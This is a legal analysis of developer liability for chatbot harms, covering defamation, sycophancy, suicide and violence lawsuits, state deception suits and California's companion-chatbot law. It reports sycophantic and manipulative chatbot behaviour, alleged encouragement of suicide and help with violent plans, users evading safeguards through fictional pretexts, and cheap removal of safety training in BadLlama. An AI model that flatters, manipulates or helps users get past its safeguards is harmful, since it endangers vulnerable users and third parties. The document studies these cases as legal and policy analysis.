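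Most other claims have ended before a court could consider these points. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing confused him with a man with a nearly identical name who was convicted of a terrorism offence, and in 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and kept producing falsehoods about him after he complained. His case would have tested the argument from notice, but Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

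Starbuck sued Google that October for at least $15 million, alleging that its models had invented accusations of sexual assault against him. The next month, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had misused developer tools to induce hallucinations and had not identified anyone who was misled. As a public figure, he also has to prove actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a claim with fewer of these problems. It sued Google in 2025 because AI summaries at the top of Google's search results included the false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it claims more than $100 million in losses. Google says it corrected the error quickly after learning of it. Unlike Walters, the company can point to readers who apparently believed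 the statement and to money it lost as a result. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company will need to prove only negligence, and the main question will be what Google did to keep its summaries accurate before anyone complained.

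## When is a developer liable for a model that manipulates its user?

Wolf River Electric can point to a false sentence and to customers who apparently believed it, but people who sue over manipulation often have no such sentence. They complain that a chatbot agreed with a vulnerable user, comforted him and kept him talking for months while he got worse. Much of what it wrote may have been true or a matter of opinion. Their cases therefore depend on how the model came to behave that way and whether the law counts that behaviour as a defect.

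### How a model learns to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter its users at the expense of truth or safety. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

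The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. OpenAI has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with a set of reward signals, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness, others safety or popularity with users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

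OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, as one would expect with a model that flatters its users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It gave the users' feedback more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

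This is unusually good evidence of carelessness, because OpenAI knew of a risk, didn't test for it and overrode a warning. But the update was live for only a few days, and Adam Raine, whose parents brought the best-known suit against OpenAI, died two weeks before its release. His parents can use the episode to show what OpenAI knew and what it didn't test, but they still have to prove that GPT-4o was defective before the update.

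The plaintiffs object to more than sycophancy. In a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for seven of them also list a memory that stores intimate details from earlier conversations, human-like mannerisms that convey empathy, responses that prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They allege that these features made users psychologically dependent on ChatGPT and displaced other people in their lives. OpenAI's account only partly supports them on memory, because the company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

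The length of the conversation also matters. One sympathetic reply to a despairing message may be harmless, or even kind, but hundreds of replies that accept the user's view of life may be harmful, and a test that scores one answer at a time won't detect the difference. In its first statement on the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

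### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first court to examine a manipulation claim in detail did so in a case about Character.AI, a companion app. Its users chat with "characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. The characters stutter and say "Uhm", and three dots appear while they "type". The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) come from the complaint. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social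 media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could "come home" to her right then. The character urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders, supplied the company with computing power and later licensed its model. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies argued that the suit resembled earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. It also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, that product liability does not apply to a service or to ideas, and that it had owed Sewell no duty.

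In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed. On product liability, she separated the allegations about content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) from those about design (the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms and the inability to filter out indecent material). Other courts had refused to treat the ideas in a violent video game as a product, but a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as one when a pedestrian blamed it for distracting the driver who hit him. Conway followed the Lyft case. The conversations may have harmed Sewell, she reasoned, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

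That reasoning is much stronger for some features than for others. A working age check might have kept a 14-year-old off the app, preventing the conversations altogether. It is harder to say that the conversations were possible only because the characters stuttered. Conway did not have to consider each feature separately at that stage, but a jury would have had to.

The judge also let Garcia pursue claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, the last over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which may seem the closest fit for manipulation. In Florida, that claim requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and everything here happened on a screen. The conduct also had to be aimed at Garcia or take place in her presence. *Garcia* would be of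 little help to a plaintiff who suffered only distress, with no death or bodily injury.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence or any appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may therefore follow the order or ignore it.

### Is it speech?

Conway first held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller rely on its customers' rights. She then declined to hold, "at this stage", that the model's output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had not explained how words strung together by a language model do so. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool choose.

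*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's analysis "cursory" and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, reads Conway's hesitation as discomfort with a new question. The critics have a point. If listeners have their own rights, as Conway accepted, it is odd for those rights to depend on whether anyone meant something by the words, since a person can learn as much from a paragraph a model composed as from one a human wrote.

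A company that wins this point can still lose the case. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the Constitution does not protect all speech and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. That argument has limits. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court reviewed the conviction of a man who had used online chats to urge people to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it.

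*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) is the California precedent that helps OpenAI most. The parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs, and an appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their suit. But Osbourne recorded those songs for the public, whereas a chatbot replies to one person about his own plans after he has disclosed them, and a court could easily find that difference decisive.

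Claims about sycophancy may also survive where claims about particular sentences fail. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user believes, so a court can condemn the tendency without disapproving of any particular idea. A judge who ordered OpenAI to give less weight to users' thumbs-up ratings would be regulating a training method. But the tendency injures people only through the words the model produces, so defendants will argue that the claim really targets those words.

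### Section 230

Section 230 has played a smaller part than its prominence suggests. It covers only information from someone else, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of it. ChatGPT composes its replies, so OpenAI appears at least partly responsible for them. The defence is more plausible where a chatbot does little more than repeat a web page.

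It is not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers, although Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected the defence. *Garcia*, the leading case, doesn't resolve the question, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. The clearest rejections concern social media. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge refused to end suits over harm to young users' mental health on Section 230 grounds and sent three of them to trial. Social media companies have a stronger claim to this protection because other people write the posts. If they can't use it to block a claim about design, a company whose own model wrote the messages probably can't either.

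### *Raine* and the California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had coached him towards his death. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* case file lists their claims as strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, plus wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

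In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Raine had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the reply of the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

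The 100 referrals may help the family as much as the company. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system detected a boy in danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. The argument that he disguised the purpose of his questions also has a weakness. Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a suicidal teenager might invent a pretext for his questions.

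In a later lawsuit, on November 6, 2025, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleged that ChatGPT had caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They and six other plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. A parallel federal suit over that killing continues, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

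On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). One judge manages the shared questions, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o, but the cases are not a class action, and each plaintiff must still prove how the model injured a particular person.

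The order also froze the twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, which delayed the kind of ruling that made *Garcia* important. In August 2026 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. There is no known ruling on the merits and no known trial date.

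### Proving what caused a suicide

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. Florida law, which Judge Conway applied, generally imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has custody of the person, as a hospital does. She avoided that rule by relying on the broader duty of anyone who creates a foreseeable danger.

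California's nearest precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide argued that the pastors counselling him should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is not a therapist either, but the parents in *Nally* accused the pastors of doing too little, while the families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT made matters worse. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals case, allows liability for a suicide if the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition in which the victim could not resist the impulse. The families therefore need evidence from the chat logs that ChatGPT's replies did active harm by deepening the user's despair, discouraging the user from confiding in anyone else, or helping with a plan.

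The plaintiffs must also show that Raine's death would probably not have happened without OpenAI's conduct. Under California law, that conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not be the only one. A history of suicidal thoughts is therefore not a complete defence for OpenAI, and it may even strengthen the argument that the danger was foreseeable. But it gives the jury another explanation for the death, and no one can tell from the chat log what would have happened to Raine without the chatbot.

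The case of Mathias Habib, filed in October 2026, would test causation where the user had no apparent vulnerability. Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation that brought the case, says he was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT allegedly drew him into talking about philosophy without being asked, and persuaded him that to live was to suffer and that dying would set him free. Police investigating the death found nothing in his family or emotional life to explain it. If that is right, OpenAI will have fewer rival explanations to offer. It could still reply that some teenagers die by suicide without showing any signs that others notice, and that philosophers have always discussed whether life is worth living.

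Two other suits filed that week, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation led to psychosis from which both are recovering. Survivors can testify about what they believed and why, and defence lawyers can cross-examine them. When the user has died, the family has only the chat log, which contains all of the user's exchanges with the model but little about the rest of their life.

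### What would a safer design have been?

The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that cuts off requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If this is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the safeguard was infeasible.

A user who is refused song lyrics loses very little, but a user in despair whose chatbot suddenly stops answering may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. A more defensible design would have the model refuse any help with self-harm and stop agreeing with the user's hopelessness, but keep talking and point to a crisis line. This is also harder to build, because the model has to recognise danger across a long conversation in which the user may be hiding it.

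A second alternative is a less sycophantic model. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o within about 24 hours in April 2025, which proves that a better version than the withdrawn one was available. The plaintiffs also call the previous version defective. To prove that, their experts would need to show that different reward signals, a shorter memory or a less human manner would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product for other users.

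If the judge orders OpenAI to give the experts access to the model, they could feed a recorded conversation into an altered version and see how its replies differ. Few accident cases allow such a direct test. The method works well for the first reply but gets steadily worse after that, because the real user would have responded to different replies in ways that nobody can reconstruct.

California's rule shifting the burden of proof to the company may help the plaintiffs most, because OpenAI holds the models, the test results and the usage data.

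### The states' suits for deception

A state attorney general can avoid several of these problems by suing over what the company told the public. Consumer protection statutes forbid businesses from misleading their customers, and a state enforcing them usually has to show only that a practice was likely to deceive a reasonable person. It does not have to prove what caused any one death or establish whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Section 230 does not shield a company from liability for its own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

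On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state argues that ChatGPT is dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for contributing to mass shootings. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants Sam Altman held personally liable. The penalties could run into billions of dollars. Florida's statute on deceptive practices allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total could reach $1 billion if a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations. Uthmeier has also opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Rinkerman (2026).

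Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts, so nine state courts may now reach different conclusions. The states cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and OpenAI's allegedly unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent. OpenAI responds that it has built protections for younger users.

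The states will do best where OpenAI made specific claims that can be checked, such as an age rating or a promised share of computing power. A general assurance that a product is safe is easier to defend as opinion or ordinary sales talk. Deception law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, which is only partly good, because a developer that advertised nothing about safety would be harder to sue but its users would be no safer. Penalties generally go to the state, so a bereaved family may get nothing even if the state wins.

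Private plaintiffs can also use these statutes, but they have to prove that the deception harmed them. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that characters that insisted they were real people might have misled Sewell, but noted that his mother had not alleged that he believed the "therapist" characters were licensed.

### What the social media cases add

Both kinds of suit are modeled on suits against social media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a young woman's suit over addictive design. Lawyers suing OpenAI can now argue that juries will accept each theory. The verdicts do not bind any court in a chatbot case, and they offer little guidance on suicide. Even within the Los Angeles litigation, a Meta lawyer opposed a joint trial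 for the next two plaintiffs, arguing that theirs were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 carries even less legal weight, since a company can settle without conceding anything. But Bernard and Hendrix suggest that it may have made the states more eager to sue, and they note that many of the new claims against OpenAI resemble the ones Meta had just settled.

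### California's companion chatbot law

California has also written some of the missing duties into a statute. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to a "companion chatbot", an AI system that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes. Because the definition depends on what a system is capable of, it could cover ChatGPT, which was not designed as a companion but which people use for company. OpenAI could dispute the label, and a court would then have to decide what a general-purpose model is for.

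The law places its duties on the deployer, which must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. The deployer must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. For users it knows to be minors, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

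Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In a death case, the $1,000 minimum is trivial, and the law matters more because it replaces an argument about reasonable care with a question of fact, such as whether the deployer had a protocol and followed it. A plaintiff may also be able to use a violation to prove negligence per se, the doctrine Scott Winters relies on.

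SB 243 was not yet law when Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin died in 2025. It also does little about sycophancy. A chatbot that tells its user every three hours that it is an AI, and gives out a crisis line number, can comply with most of the statute and still agree with everything the user says.

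## When is a developer liable for what a user does to others?

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on how to carry out the attack (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026). State authorities had already disclosed that the chatbot gave him information about timing, location and weapons.

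In her complaint, Novak Jones reports, she calls ChatGPT a co-conspirator and accuses it of supplying information the gunman used over months of planning. She separately accuses it of never flagging or escalating his conversations, although he had discussed mass shootings in them. OpenAI's spokesman answered that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". In September OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, had filed another suit in August, as Cross reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

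The argument about warning is a good answer to the accusation that the developer failed to stop the user, but a weak one to the accusation that the developer helped the user, because the law treats the two very differently.

A North Carolina suit alleges both manipulation and help with a crime. James Gates, who says he survived a poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on November 5, 2026, on nine legal grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). He alleges that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that it then allegedly wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

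### The duty to control or warn

Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a murder plot in a bar and doesn't call the police has usually committed no tort. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes an exception where the defendant has a "special relation" with the dangerous person or with the victim. For example, employers must take some care to control their employees, and prisons must take some care to control their inmates. OpenAI can cut off a user's account, but it has no such control over what the user does offline.

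The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The campus police briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

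The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat identified no particular victim. This requirement is a serious obstacle for the victims of a mass shooting, who are often strangers to the gunman, but much less of one for Gates, whose wife allegedly discussed killing him in particular. Florida law is even less favourable to plaintiffs. An appeals court there refused to adopt *Tarasoff* at all in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), although the legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police.

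OpenAI has rejected the comparison to a therapist in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens on February 10, 2026. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) reports that by September these suits had pushed the number of consumer-harm cases against the company above 50. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a motion that became public on December 7, denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". The denial is plausible because a therapist is trained to assess danger and knows the patient, while OpenAI has a vast number of users and has met none of them.

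Another exception, negligent entrustment, makes a person liable for supplying a dangerous thing to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court allowed this claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunken customer, who shot his former girlfriend with it. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company would have to persuade the court that giving someone access to an online service counts as supplying a thing. She would also need evidence that the company had reason to know the particular user was dangerous, since knowing that some users are dangerous is not enough.

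Plaintiffs don't need any of these exceptions if the company's own conduct raised the risk, because the no-duty rule covers only failures to act. The judge in *Garcia* found a duty this way, also under Florida law. The widow can argue that she is suing over the answers ChatGPT gave, and OpenAI can reply that accurate answers to ordinary questions add little to the danger. She seems to have the better argument on duty. Breach will be harder to prove, because each answer may have been harmless alone, and she would have to show that a reasonable developer's system would have connected them.

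### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, meaning one that frees everyone who acted earlier from liability. Under the modern rule in the second Restatement, a crime doesn't free the defendant from liability if the defendant's conduct was careless because that kind of crime was likely. Florida's supreme court applied similar reasoning in *Vining v. Avis Rent-A-Car* (1977). Avis had allegedly left a car at Miami's airport with the key in the ignition. A thief took it and injured someone in a crash, and the court let the victim sue Avis.

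Developers train models to refuse help with violence because they expect some users to ask for it. If a developer did that training carelessly, it is hard to call the resulting violence unforeseeable. OpenAI will define the risk more narrowly and say that nobody could have foreseen this attack by this man.

The widow must also prove that ChatGPT made a difference. If the gunman would have found the same facts with a search engine, the attack would have happened anyway. She might still succeed by showing that ChatGPT's answers made the attack deadlier. Gates has a potentially stronger argument, because he alleges that ChatGPT helped create both his wife's wish to kill him and the plan to do it. To prove this, he needs evidence of what she believed before she started using the chatbot. Their marriage was already breaking down, which could also explain her wish.

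### Aiding and abetting

Someone who knowingly gives substantial help to a wrongdoer can be liable for the wrong itself. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a woman kept the accounts for the burglar she lived with. He killed a homeowner during a break-in, and the court held her liable for the death even though she hadn't known about that burglary. It reasoned that she knew she was assisting some kind of criminal enterprise, and that violence was a foreseeable result.

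The US Supreme Court relied on *Halberstam* in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the Islamic State used their platforms. The court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and that the more substantial the help, the less proof of knowledge a plaintiff needs. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. The court was interpreting a federal terrorism statute, so the ruling doesn't bind state courts on state tort law, but it draws on the same common-law principles.

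A chatbot arguably gives more help than Twitter did, since it composes an answer for one person's purpose. But the developer's knowledge is difficult to establish, because the law ordinarily attributes employees' knowledge to their company, and a model isn't an employee. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the same gap in English criminal law. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into royal grounds with a crossbow to kill the Queen, after an AI companion had called his plan "very wise". Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but that software has no guilty mind.

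Florida's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Under the reasoning in *Taamneh*, this claim looks weaker than a negligence claim unless somebody at OpenAI knew what the gunman was doing. Proof of knowledge would also help Florida overcome a free-speech defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar murder victims' families from suing the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book.

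### What the company could see and what it knew

OpenAI can read its users' conversations, but it may not have done so. If courts required actual knowledge, a company could avoid liability by not reading them. Under negligence law, courts avoid this problem by also considering what a reasonable company would have found out. They must then decide how much monitoring is reasonable, and a jury that has just heard about a massacre may find every missed warning inexcusable.

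The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have much better evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger than the Florida widow has. OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, and she later opened a second account. Altman has since written that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology doesn't establish a legal duty, but the internal debate undermines any claim that OpenAI couldn't have seen the danger.

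The plaintiffs must still show that the police would have acted on a report and prevented an attack eight months later. For aiding and abetting, they must also connect what the staff knew in June to help that ChatGPT gave her, some of which may have come through an account that nobody had linked to her. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. It also says that she complained about newer, more cautious versions, announced that she would use another company's model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, the safeguards were having some effect, and ChatGPT may have mattered less towards the end. But the refusals also gave OpenAI a very large number of warnings about her.

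A user's deception weakens the case for holding the developer liable if it would have fooled a reasonable reviewer. A user who says he is researching a novel, and asks only questions that a novelist might ask, gives the developer little reason for suspicion. The developer's excuse is much weaker if the user has already disclosed a violent plan in the same conversation, or if any mention of fiction is enough to get the system to answer.

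### Should getting past the safeguards excuse the developer?

A developer can cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which New York's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for a worker's hand injury after the factory had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. The manufacturer had supplied a safe machine, which the factory then deliberately made dangerous. A user who spends hours tricking a model into answering has arguably done the same. No safeguard stops everyone, and a developer that had to pay damages whenever a user evaded its safeguards would be close to strictly liable for its users' crimes.

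However, a user who rewords a question hasn't altered the model. Developers know that people try to evade safeguards, and they hire testers to try it before release. The victim had no part in the deception, so it seems unfair for the user's dishonesty to defeat the victim's claim against the developer. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that her ingenuity in evading the safeguards should relieve it of liability.

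Excusing developers whenever a user evades their safeguards would be too broad. Courts could ask how difficult the evasion was, whether the developer knew about the technique, and what it would have cost to block it. They would rarely excuse a developer if the method had circulated online for months, but often would if it was new and had taken an expert weeks to find. Punishing the user doesn't rule out liability for the developer. Krook proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass safeguards, alongside strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm.

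### The privacy cost of reporting users

A duty to report dangerous users would expose many harmless ones, because very few people plan attacks. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 planners and about 100,000 other people. Reviewers would have to read all those private conversations and decide whom to report. A company that was liable for failing to report but not for false alarms would probably report too many people, and armed police would go to some of their homes.

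The duty could also make people less safe if it deterred users from discussing violent thoughts with a system that might calm them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made this argument about therapy. The majority answered that confidentiality must give way when disclosure is essential to avert danger to others, but it was considering patients whom a professional had assessed in person.

Federal law on child sexual abuse material offers a narrower model. Online services must report apparent abuse material when they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it. An equivalent rule for chatbots might require a report only when a human reviewer has found a serious, specific and imminent threat. Most users would not be reported, but companies would again have a reason to employ fewer reviewers. The rule might not have covered Van Rootselaar either, depending on how specific her scenarios were.

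Existing privacy law is probably not much of an obstacle to a voluntary warning. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what online services may disclose about users' messages, makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Bot Mutiny reports that on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed and found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on court records and did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

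### What a shield like the gun makers' would remove

Gun makers have a defence that AI companies lack. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of firearms over crimes that other people commit with them. Congress passed it after many cities sued the gun industry. Its exceptions include negligent entrustment and knowing violations of laws on the sale or marketing of guns. It also allows claims over defective guns, unless the shooting was a deliberate crime.

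In 2019 Connecticut's supreme court used the marketing exception to let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting's victims sue Remington over its advertising, and they settled for $73 million in 2022. The US Supreme Court read another part of the exception narrowly in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico accused gun makers of aiding illegal sales. Relying on *Taamneh*, the court held that supplying dealers while knowing that some of them break the law was not enough to make the gun makers liable for aiding those sales.

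A similar shield for AI would probably end the Florida widow's negligence and design claims before she could see OpenAI's internal records. Gates would probably lose his claims too, even though he alleges that the model helped cause the crime as well as assisting it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could try to use the exception for entrustment, because OpenAI had flagged the shooter. States could still sue over deceptive marketing. Suits by users over medical advice or suicide would mostly survive, because no one in those cases misused the model to commit a crime.

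The argument for a shield is that a company selling a lawful and useful product shouldn't pay for other people's crimes. This has some force for a model whose users are overwhelmingly law-abiding. But a gun maker loses contact with a gun once it is sold, while a developer that runs its own model processes every request and can refuse any of them. Federal law also shields gun makers while requiring dealers to be licensed and their customers to undergo background checks, and people who want to use a chatbot face nothing comparable.

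### Models with public weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can't read those conversations, ban a dangerous user or fix a safeguard in copies that people already have. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 undoing the safety training of a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, while preserving its general abilities.

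A victim of such a model's misuse has few of the claims available against OpenAI. The developer doesn't know who the user is, which defeats most claims for entrustment or for aiding and abetting. It also has no conversation to report. If the user retrained the model, the developer has a stronger argument under *Robinson* than a company whose user only reworded a question.

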